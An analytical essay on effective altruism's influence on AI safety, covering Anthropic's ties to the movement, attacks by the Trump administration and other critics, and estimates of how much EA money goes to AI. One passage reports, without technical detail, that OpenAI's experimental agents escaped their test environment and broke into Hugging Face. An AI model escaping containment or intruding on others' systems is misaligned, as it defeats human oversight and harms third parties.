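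EAs were still arguing about this in 2025, when the pseudonymous forum user burner2 (2025) applied the board's phrase about Altman to Anthropic in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. One commenter pointed out that Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known tie to EA or AI safety, had also voted against Altman, and that the board could not have removed Altman without his vote. Another replied that the complaints about Altman were almost all about safety procedures, and that both sides had come to treat the dispute as a referendum on EA by the time Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, switched to Altman's side.

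WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders may discount this finding because OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman was back in charge by then. But D'Angelo's vote also suggests that the board had reasons unrelated to EA. The EA label still did damage, because people argued about the philosophy of Altman's critics when they might have asked what he had done.

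### Advice that looks like one movement's

Policymakers may also discount advice if everyone giving it seems to belong to the same group. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, faced this problem in September 2026. Amodei had proposed that AI companies give METR's evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The New York Post responded with a hostile article about METR's links to EA, which *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (Arvinte, 2026) relayed to Romanian readers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had been involved in EA at university, and METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Amodei's former housemate Christiano led. These links give officials an excuse to ignore METR's measurements, though they don't show that the measurements are wrong.

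Some EAs have a more careful version of this worry. In the discussion under *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, one participant guessed that EA-minded people held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another replied that this gave the whole movement a conflict of interest, and that EAs might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI too harshly or propose rules that suited Anthropic. The commenter wouldn't trust EA's opinion of cryptocurrency or Asana, Moskovitz's software company, either, but EA doesn't exist to advise people on those. A policymaker who knew about the shares could reasonably expect EAs to prove that their proposals were unbiased, which is hard in such a technical field.

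Separating AI safety from EA would not remove this conflict, because the separate organisations could still take money from the same shareholders. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers of its claims should have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The commenter suggested a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose the grants, which would help whether or not AI safety separated from EA.

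### The ideas, the community and the word

People who distance themselves from EA can give up different things. A researcher might stop calling herself an effective altruist but still give away a tenth of her income and go to EA conferences. Another might lose touch with everyone in the movement but still choose her projects by scale, neglectedness and tractability.

People often call themselves "EA-adjacent" if they share some of the movement's ideas or have friends in it but do not want the label. The term covers both outsiders who like a few of the ideas and people who have spent their whole careers in EA organisations, so it is a poor guide to what someone believes. Caleb Parikh, a grantmaker, once described 13 prominent people working on AI as "at the very least EA-adjacent", including Yudkowsky, who led a neighbouring movement, and Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell.

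Some people avoid the community because of how it treats its leaders. A participant in the forum discussion who had recruited for leadership jobs in EA said a fair number of candidates had declined for reasons such as not wanting strangers to criticise their personal lives on the forum.

Except for Zabel's, the statements below come from burner2's post and its comments, Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and The Standard.

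| Date | Who | What they said or did | Ideas | Community | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Claire Zabel, Open Philanthropy | Urged recruiters to say less about EA | Kept | Kept | Used less with recruits |
| March 2025 | Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | Said she did not "identify with that terminology" | Some kept | Close personal ties remain | Rejected |
| Spring 2025 | An Anthropic employee | Wrote "I identify as an EA" on the forum | Kept | Kept | Kept |
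| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Became Coefficient Giving | Kept | Still funds it | Never in its name |
| October 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Said he was not part of EA | Some kept | Says he is outside it, though people close to him are not | Rejected |

The people MacAskill met at Constellation no longer see much need to compare causes, which is a bigger break with EA than refusing to use its name. They have moved further from EA's ideas than anyone in the table.

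### Open Philanthropy's new name

Some critics think Open Philanthropy changed its name to escape EA's reputation. *Anthropic’s IPO Will Make Its Effective Altruist-Aligned Founders Worth Hundreds of Billions*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, asserts in passing that the funder did so partly to distance itself from FTX.

Coefficient Giving did not mention FTX or effective altruism when it explained its change of name. For most of its history it had given away money for Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. By early 2025 it was also working with many other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. It had chosen the word "open" in 2014, when it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it found this hard to keep up as it grew. Its leaders debated a new name in February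 2025 and hired an agency, which suggested "Coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever comes with it.

This explanation fits what the funder has done. It turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join, and it told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. The old name also mentioned neither EA nor FTX, so dropping it would have been an odd way for the funder to distance itself from them. The explanation comes from the funder's communications director, who joined in 2024 to rethink its public image, so concern for its reputation may have played some part. But the funder still compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and the team that funds EA community work kept the same staff and job.

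### Anthropic and the charge of evasion

Anthropic's leaders have said the most about not being effective altruists, though they have also had the most ties to the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Co-founder Ben Mann published an essay in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, joined the company in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Fortune (2025) after he updated his LinkedIn profile.

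Two months later Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

A post by burner2 called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to EA were not strong. Besides the history above, burner2 cited the company's early investors, trustees such as Robinson, and a stated company value of maximising "positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". In burner2's view, the leaders could simply have said that EA principles motivated many people at Anthropic. Their evasion made burner2 trust them less to be honest when the stakes were higher. This matters because the public has to take Anthropic's warnings about AI partly on trust.

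Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with the term, and many people in AI safety agreed with her that it was outdated. Her claim not to be an expert is harder to accept. A commenter noted that she is married to the co-founder of two of the movement's main organisations, and that their 2017 wedding page said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Others thought it unfair to bring up the wedding page. The Anthropic employee who identifies as an EA thought the quotes, taken alone, gave "a pretty misleading picture" of the company, but sympathised with anyone interviewed by a journalist who might be looking for the most damaging thing to print.

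Each statement can be defended on its own, but together they falsely suggested that EA had little to do with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei later gave a better account, comparing herself to people who share some of a political ideology without belonging to the party. Her brother's public views fit that description. In a January 2026 essay quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he wrote that rich people have an obligation to help with the problems AI creates and regretted that so many people in technology had grown cynical about philanthropy. Many philanthropists with no interest in EA would agree with both points.

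One commenter on burner2's post made the fair suggestion that people who really have left effective altruism should admit they once belonged and ideally explain what changed. By that standard, "I'm not part of it" is an incomplete answer from someone who signed the movement's pledge so early.

Calling Anthropic an EA company would be just as misleading. The employee described it as far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than an EA organisation. Much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with EA. Still, nearly 30 of its staff registered for an EA conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined, and three of them were recruiters.

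Some EAs think those who benefit from the movement owe it some public credit. They argue that if Anthropic hires people whom EA trained and never says so, donors and volunteers will undervalue the movement's work, and less of it will get done. One commenter replied that Anthropic gives a great deal back through its safety research, its founders' promised donations and the profits of its early investors. Some EAs also see an advantage in public distance between the two, because a scandal at Anthropic would then do EA less harm. EA has already tied its reputation to one wealthy company that failed.

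So far, denial has not protected Anthropic from suspicion. Curi and Caputo report that the White House memo placed Dario Amodei among the people who "built" the EA network, although he had said he was not a member. In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) described some of the company's newly rich staff as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". Nobody knows how much worse the attacks would have been if Anthropic's leaders and staff had used the label openly.

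### MacAskill's attack on the "PR mentality"

MacAskill thinks EA's leaders made a similar mistake after FTX. In his October 2025 essay, he accused them of adopting a "PR mentality", choosing what to say based on what would help EA's brand rather than on which ideas were true and important. He thought this had failed even as public relations, because after a couple of years of effort to improve the brand, he saw mainly a decline in online discussion and a growing belief that EA was finished.

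He also argued that EA cannot avoid controversy because it exists to promote ideas that most people do not already accept. It had angered the left through its association with billionaires, the right through its association with SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024), and the technology industry over Altman's dismissal. He concluded that a little more controversy would do little harm. He wanted experienced people, including those now working on AI, to acknowledge their ties to EA and discuss its ideas in public once or twice a year.

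This is a good argument for candour, but it applies better to EA than to AI safety. A movement that spreads unpopular ideas has to accept being unpopular, but an organisation that tests AI models has a narrower job and needs people who dislike EA to trust its results. Such an organisation can keep EA out of its name and hiring without hiding anything, provided its staff answer honestly when asked about their ties. MacAskill does not want everyone in AI safety to join EA either, though as one of EA's founders he has more reason than most to want people to keep using its name.

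### Do people with an EA outlook do better safety work?

Candour alone would not justify keeping AI safety close to EA. MacAskill's stronger argument is that people with an EA outlook do far more valuable work on AI safety and biological risks than other people. By that outlook he means moral seriousness, a determination to find the truth, attention to the scale of problems and a willingness to make personal sacrifices. He thinks the best work comes from understanding the whole situation, noticing something important that almost nobody is doing, and doing it. One of his examples is AI control, the study of how to stop AI systems from causing harm even if their goals are bad. Another is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked much of his family's wealth to be free to criticise the company.

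His evidence is thin. He relies mainly on Parikh's 13 names because, he says, many of his examples are sensitive and he doesn't have permission to discuss them. A list of successful people doesn't show how many others with the same outlook achieved little. Effective altruists also arrived early and had a funder that shared their concerns, which could explain some of their success. If, for example, 70 of the 100 people working on AI safety in 2018 were effective altruists, and so were 14 of the 20 who went on to do the most important work, then effective altruists did no better than their colleagues.

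A fair test would begin before anyone knew who would succeed. Fellowships that train safety researchers could ask applicants what they believe, how involved they are in EA and whether they call themselves EAs, and keep the answers sealed. Several years later, judges who did not know the answers could rate each person's work. Some judges would have to come from outside EA, since EAs may value the kind of work that other EAs do. Researchers could then compare fellows who started in the same year with similar skills and funding.

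If the advantage disappeared in that comparison, EA's early arrival and money would more likely explain its prominence in the field. If people with the outlook did better whether or not they had ever attended an EA event, employers could look for that outlook in anyone, and a separate field would lose little. MacAskill's argument for close ties would be strongest if involvement in the community predicted better work even among people with the same beliefs. That could happen if involvement helped them collaborate, as Shlegeris has suggested to him. Even then, someone would have to weigh the gain against the loss of good researchers who stay away because of the label and would never appear in the fellowships' records.

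## The case against effective altruism's influence on AI

Most critics outside the movement object to its influence on AI, whether or not AI safety keeps the EA label, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. President Trump's allies accuse effective altruists of inventing a danger, and say that acting on it would hold America back. Writers on the left think the movement flatters the rich and neglects people whom AI already harms. The Economist is impressed by the movement's forecasts but worried about how much power its members could gain.

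### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not spontaneous. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a mocking word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe). *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums on advanced AI, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She estimated that these donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, and Sacks called this "propaganda money".

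He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much EA donors spend in each. A better test would be whether people in other rich countries, where these donors spend less, trust AI more than Americans do. The $1 billion also paid for research, not only publicity.

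Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had created the public's fears, more people would probably fear extinction. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt called by far the largest donor, replied that it wanted both to realise AI's benefits and to manage its risks.

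According to Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Sacks also suspects that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to get rules that will hurt their competitors. It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that lobbies for regulation. Whether it is true depends on the particular rule, and on whether that rule would burden Anthropic as much as its rivals. Sacks has an interest too, since he invests in technology companies.

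### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's attack on EA grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 he declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred the Pentagon's contractors from doing business with it. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

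In an announcement on X, Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He also called the philosophy "defective altruism". Jacob_Peacock (2026) copied the announcement to the EA forum in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*.

*The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, in The Dossier, made a more serious version of the Pentagon's case. It argued that even if effective altruists believe they can calculate the right moral answer, this gives them no authority to override constitutional processes. But Anthropic overrode no one by refusing to sell on certain terms, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. The objection would be much stronger if only one company could provide what the military needed, because its terms of sale would then amount to defence policy.

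The company's reasons, as The Dossier reported them, did not depend on EA either. Anthropic thought that AI was too unreliable to operate weapons by itself and that no law yet governed its use in mass surveillance. The article's criticism of Anthropic's consistency was stronger, because the company had loosened its own safety policy in response to commercial competition shortly before the showdown. That gives the public less reason to rely on Anthropic's promises, even if the company is right about surveillance.

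### The attacks of September 2026

Amodei's call on 12 September to slow the development of AI sent chip stocks down. Trump began calling fears about AI a hoax, and claimed that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" by 15 September. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

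The memo that circulated in the White House the following week came from a Trump political adviser who did not work there, so it was not a statement of government policy. The adviser accused the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Curi and Caputo noted that the memo also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not tie them directly to Amodei.

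The memo distorts what effective altruists believe. They value a foreigner's life as much as a citizen's, not more, though they often send money abroad because it goes further there. The magazine Compact published a philosophical objection to this impartiality, arguing that EA is blind to what makes a civilisation worth preserving and would dissolve America "in the name of humanity". People who think they owe more to their family and country have good reason to reject much of EA's giving. But that gives them little reason to dismiss AI risk, because an AI that killed everyone would kill their families too.

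The administration also argues that the worldview of EA and AI safety would let China win the AI race. Slowing American companies could help Chinese ones, but a right-wing investigation of the same network contains evidence against the idea that it serves Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* links Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic to the arrival of two officials, Matheny and Buchanan, in the Biden administration at about the same time. It also credits Buchanan with a role in restricting exports of the best chips to China, a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI.

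### What the network claim shows

The Stanford Review makes the most detailed claim of coordination, alleging that effective altruists planned a campaign to use OpenAI's security failure in July 2026 to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in response, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended bill the same day. Both men had received donations from Anthropic. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies published a letter calling for government action to slow automated AI development, with support from the non-profits Guidelight and Encode. METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident in August. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with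 a public warning, and Amodei's essay followed within days.

The Review then connects the people involved through grants, old jobs, forum accounts, marriages and shared houses. It prints no reply from METR, Redwood, Guidelight or Encode. The ties show that many of them moved in the same circles and could easily have talked to each other, but not that anyone planned these events.

A shared funder is especially weak evidence when one funder pays for much of a field. If one donor supported 80 of the 100 organisations working on AI safety, two picked at random would both have taken the donor's money about 64 percent of the time, even if they had never been in contact. The Review also began with people who wanted AI to slow down and then looked for their links to EA. To show that the links mattered, it would have to look for the same links among people who opposed a slowdown, and report how many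 of the letter's 1,300 signatories had any tie to the movement.

Personal ties, such as a marriage or having once shared a house, matter more when someone has to make an independent judgement, and readers can fairly ask for disclosure. But a friendship doesn't prove bias, and readers can check an evaluator's report against the evidence without knowing who the author's friends are.

The strongest evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the warning within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview in advance. The others may have known the warning was coming, or they may have found him through the article. Even if they helped him, people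 who resign in protest often plan the publicity, and helping one person with an announcement is much less than directing the whole summer's events.

The incident that set this off was real, and OpenAI disclosed it. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay, and Altman is unlikely to be acting for a movement whose associates had voted to remove him. The Review concedes that the proposals might reduce existential risk. Evidence of a hidden plan would be something like messages assigning people roles, or grants requiring recipients to take a position at an agreed time.

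Better evidence of influence comes from the Washington Examiner, which reported in November 2025 that an EA-linked non-profit had placed fellows in key government offices and that technology donors had paid for a media fellowship. Donors who pay for policy staff and journalists can affect which ideas are heard, without any conspiracy. People on every side of politics finance fellowships for this reason, and voters are entitled to know who pays for them.

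Some versions of the network claim are almost impossible to disprove. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking him to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the group's origins to effective altruists and relayed a claim that the movement had hired Republican lobbyists as "cover". If every Republican who wants controls on AI counts as cover for effective altruists, no amount of Republican support could show that people outside EA share the worry.

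### Critics on the left and in universities

Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, mocked the idea that "far-left" billionaires were using EA to take over the world, but thought the movement's own excesses were worse than the ones Trump complained about. Left-wing critics usually think effective altruists are too close to the rich and powerful.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made the academic version of this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping ideologies drive the effort to build AGI and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies use the language of safety to escape accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate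 power.

The history is a weak argument against today's effective altruists, who may not share the views of earlier thinkers. The grouping also combines people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to delay it. But Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined job, such as reading X-rays, by checking how well and how safely it does that job. Nobody has defined what AGI is for, so Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test it for safety. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

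Critics in this tradition also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased software and exploited workers. Adelstein's remark suggests that the public has kept worrying about these present harms. It is harder to know whether officials and donors have, because their time and money are limited. A hearing on runaway AI, for example, might otherwise have been about discrimination.

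Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes a different charge of diversion, arguing that EA attracted people with evidence-based charity for the global poor and then steered them to AI doom. The emphasis on AI does seem to have surprised many newcomers, as it did Matthews in 2015. But some of the founders had worried about existential risk from the start, and the movement's leaders argued openly for working on it. Newcomers who expected a focus on malaria nets could fairly complain about the marketing, but their surprise isn't evidence that anyone planned the switch.

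In October 2026 The New Republic argued that EA gives the rich a "moral permission structure" that treats their wealth as a step towards a better future. Its main example is Bankman-Fried, who admitted to a journalist after his company failed that his talk of altruism was a way to make the pursuit of money and power look noble. His admission is strong evidence about his own motives but much weaker evidence about those of other donors, and the article says that many people in the movement fund worthy projects. The argument also implies that EA protects the wealthy from criticism, but it has lately given Anthropic's founders little protection.

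The New Republic also gives the example of a hypothetical charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. By the magazine's calculation, the same money could save as many as eight lives a week if spent on malaria nets, so a strict effective altruist might call the charity harmful. That figure counts only the price of the nets. At the $5,500 per life that GiveWell estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation, the money would save fewer than two. This weakens the example but not the objection that any ranking depends on how one weighs different people's needs, and that the people doing the ranking choose the weights.

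Choosing the weights gives donors power, which they can try to extend into politics. In 2022 a political action committee that Bankman-Fried set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher, in a congressional primary in Oregon. Flynn had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, and one local called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) used the campaign to introduce its argument that EA is a "conservative project" that leaves decisions to a small set of technocrats. Flynn lost, which shows that voters could still reject the technocrats' choice.

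### The Economist's warning

An October 2026 editorial in The Economist, reprinted by the Hindustan Times, takes the danger of AI seriously and criticizes how effective altruists reason. It praises them for repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress, and notes that recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their blogs years ago. But it argues that nobody can weigh the interests of billions of living people and trillions of future ones without enormous margins of error, and that someone who believes she is acting for all of them may overlook the rights of the people around her.

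The Economist worries most that control of AI will give effective altruists great power, and that many of them in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it. It fears that a small group of people could pursue one mistaken goal with great skill, as effective altruists fear a machine could. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir and a Trump ally, made a similar but harsher comparison. Yáñez-Richards, of the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that he likened concern for AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both an enlightened few claim special knowledge of the future and use it to restrain everyone else.

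The leader gives no evidence of how many effective altruists think this way. 80,000 Hours ranks the seizure of power by small groups using AI among the world's most pressing problems, so the movement has at least recognised the danger. But a group can worry about other people's power and still trust itself too much. Anthropic's founders decided it was better for people who understood the danger to build advanced AI than to leave it to others, and that judgement is hard to separate from confidence in their own intentions.

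### How effective altruists have replied

Singer called the administration's attacks "bad faith". In his October 2026 newsletter, he argued that the movement had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the summer's hacks had confirmed this. He said he was not an "AI doomer" and believed AI could go well. In his newspaper column, he complained that the memo brought up his most controversial views on unrelated subjects without explaining his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced EA.

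Singer also wrote that effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. This concedes to critics that the movement has influenced the labs, though he considers that influence an achievement and the Stanford Review finds it sinister. They disagree about whether the ideas spread by persuasion or by manipulation. Singer's other defence is that the movement's donations have saved more lives than its attackers have. That is a good answer to people who call the movement a cult, but it doesn't address whether the movement should have so much say over AI.

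Robinson, the head of CEA, responded more mildly. He told Agence France-Presse that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement should explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to be more open, and said it was false that "EA is AI safety". Better explanations may help with people who have heard only the line about shrimp, but they won't satisfy The Economist, which understands the ideas fairly well and still objects to the movement's power. Anthropic's leaders, whom the memo accused of building the network, mostly answered by denying that they belonged to the movement.

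### If the danger is as great as they believe

Some of these criticisms depend on AI being fairly safe. If there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone, Trump is wrong to call the risk a hoax, and the donors Sacks criticized were paying for a warning people needed. Adelstein pointed out that a danger is no less real because rich people believe in it. The race with China would still matter, because an American pause might let a Chinese company build the dangerous system first. But winning would be worth little if nobody could control the system, so the race becomes a reason to seek an agreement with China.

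Other criticisms get stronger if AI is very dangerous. The Economist thinks effective altruists have probably sped up AI by helping to start competing companies, and the greater the risk, the worse that mistake would be. Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can test AGI properly would also count more against Anthropic's plan to build it than against people who want to stop its development. And if AI will give its owners enormous power, it matters more that a few donors fund much of the work of checking them. Evaluators who depend on the same money may share blind spots, even if they are honest and have never coordinated.

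Being right about a danger also doesn't give people the right to decide for everyone else what to do about it. Amodei asked both the government and the AI companies to act. A law that Congress debated and passed would answer much of what Sankar and The Economist object to, even if effective altruists had proposed it first, but a private agreement among a few company heads would not, even if it made everyone safer.

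## How much effective altruist money goes to AI

In an Agence France-Presse article that the Khaleej Times published in November 2026, Robinson said that global health had for many years received "much more money than AI". Two weeks later Jacobin reported that Coefficient Giving had put nearly $490 million of its 2025 grants into long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health.

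Whether AI or global health receives more effective altruist money depends on which money is counted. AI probably received about a quarter of all effective altruist money in 2025, and global health about half. Of Coefficient Giving's own money, probably about two-fifths went to AI and a third to health. Nobody publishes an exact figure for AI, so these estimates depend on several choices about what to count.

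### Whose money counts

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives the widest count, covering more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them. By the count of Lucas Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. About 50 percent went to global health, 30 percent to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from about 20 percent in 2024), 10 percent to animal welfare and 5 percent to climate change. Moore calls the split rough, and he used Claude to help produce it.

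Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion of this and GiveWell about $490 million, not counting what Coefficient gives through GiveWell. All of GiveWell's money goes to global health, so AI's share depends heavily on whether the total includes gifts from GiveWell's donors. Some of these more than 35,000 donors are committed effective altruists, but someone who gives $200 for malaria nets after reading a newspaper article may never have heard of the movement.

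Moore also leaves some money out. He counts only gifts to charities that an evaluator has recommended or funded, so he includes $180 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved. Several funders did not give him figures, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which he thinks probably still moves more than $10 million a year. He lists Longview Philanthropy at about $30 million, while *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* cites a Longview employee who put its 2025 total above $60 million. The missing AI money could raise AI's share by a few percentage points, but it is too small to change the overall picture.

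Another method is to add up everything received by the kinds of charity effective altruists favour, whoever gave it. A commenter on the movement's forum suggested that most of this money may come from grantmakers that the other counts leave out, since evidence-based work on global poverty is older than the movement. Counting this way would probably make AI's share much smaller, but the total would include money from outside the movement, such as what governments spend on malaria nets.

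### Which grants count as AI

Moore's 30 percent covers pandemics and other catastrophes as well as AI, so AI could have received at most that share. The minimum is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion in total giving but doesn't divide it by cause. It gives one figure for AI: grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. This excludes its grants for AI policy.

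The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, concentrates much more heavily on AI. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations. About $29.4 million, or 86 percent, was for AI and $2.6 million was for biosecurity. The rest was for other subjects, including fertility, forecasting and mathematics.

The 86 percent figure depends on how one counts grants to organisations that work on both AI and another cause, such as engineered viruses. Counting only the groups that clearly work on AI gives $28.2 million, and adding every group that does some AI work gives $30.6 million. The 86 percent uses the midpoint. It is also based on what each group did in the past two years, which matters because many had recently switched to AI.

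Grants for building the movement are harder to classify. Coefficient Giving's programme on catastrophic risks has helped pay for CEA, whose conferences include sessions on malaria and farmed animals. This money could all be counted under catastrophic risks, based on the funder's programme, or split among causes, based on the conference sessions.

### Money raised, money granted and money spent

Funding totals can differ widely depending on whether they count money raised or money directed to charities. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) records $616 million raised in the year to January 2026 but only $427 million directed to charities. GiveWell prefers to begin each year with enough money to cover that year's grants, so much of what donors gave in 2025 will pay for later grants.

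Coefficient Giving's funding of GiveWell illustrates the same problem. In 2023 Coefficient promised $300 million over three years, and GiveWell recorded $100 million of this as raised in each year. In 2025 GiveWell used $128 million of Coefficient's money for grants, some of it left over from earlier commitments. Adding Coefficient's total to GiveWell's without removing the overlap would count at least $100 million twice.

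The amount GiveWell reports as "directed" in a year can differ from the amount spent. GiveWell counts all of a three-year grant in the first year, and it may pay less than that if the charity fails to meet the conditions.

Moore's figure for GiveWell is close to the roughly $516 million it received from donors other than Coefficient. Those donors' money funded only about $300 million of GiveWell's grants. Counting grants instead of donations would cut Moore's total to roughly $1.8 billion and global health's share from 50 to about 45 percent.

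### A count that changed within weeks

For several years the most detailed public record of effective altruist funding ended in 2022. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a post on the movement's forum, extended it by combining grant lists from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with a total from Animal Charity Evaluators. Its compiler removed duplicate grants and adjusted for inflation. At first the data seemed to show that funding had fallen steadily since FTX collapsed, and that spending on AI and other long-term causes was crowding out spending on global health.

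Readers soon noticed that Open Philanthropy's public list seemed to be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, because Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and doesn't publish others at all. They also found the GiveWell estimate too low. GiveWell's list looked complete only to the end of June, so the compiler had doubled the first-half total to estimate the full year. That gave about $195 million, but GiveWell expected to grant $350 million and eventually committed $418 million, more than twice the estimate.

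The compiler corrected both figures, added Longview and Founders Pledge, and withdrew the conclusion that funding was falling. The claim that global health was losing out also looked weak for earlier years. One commenter compared 2022 with 2024 and found that funding had fallen by 9 percent for global health and by 13 percent for long-term causes. Within Open Philanthropy's long-term grants, funding for AI had been growing while funding for the other areas stayed about level.

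The post now directs readers to a newer dataset, which *EA Grants Database* introduced on the forum in February 2026. A script collects what the major funders publish, so the dataset is easy to update. The first version showed no Coefficient grants after September, and its smallest entries looked like errors in reading the data. The creator fixed both problems.

Jacobin took its figures from this database, which explains part of its disagreement with Moore. Its total for Coefficient was about $840 million, while Coefficient reported more than $1 billion. Jacobin and Moore nearly agree on catastrophic risks, at $490 million and about $500 million. But they differ on health, where Moore's percentages imply about $350 million and Jacobin found $150 million. Unpublished grants may explain some of the gap. Some of it may also be Coefficient money that reached charities through GiveWell and is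 listed under GiveWell's name, since removing duplicates usually means crediting a grant to only one funder.

### AI's share in 2025

The table uses Moore's figures for 2025, the latest complete year. Its estimate for AI is four-fifths of the money for catastrophic risks. That share is a guess, slightly lower than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 86 percent because Coefficient also has a team working on pandemics.

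| Whose money counts | Total | Global health | All catastrophic risks | AI (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the funders Moore counted | $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| The same, without GiveWell's own donors | $1.5 billion | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Coefficient Giving alone | $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 40% |

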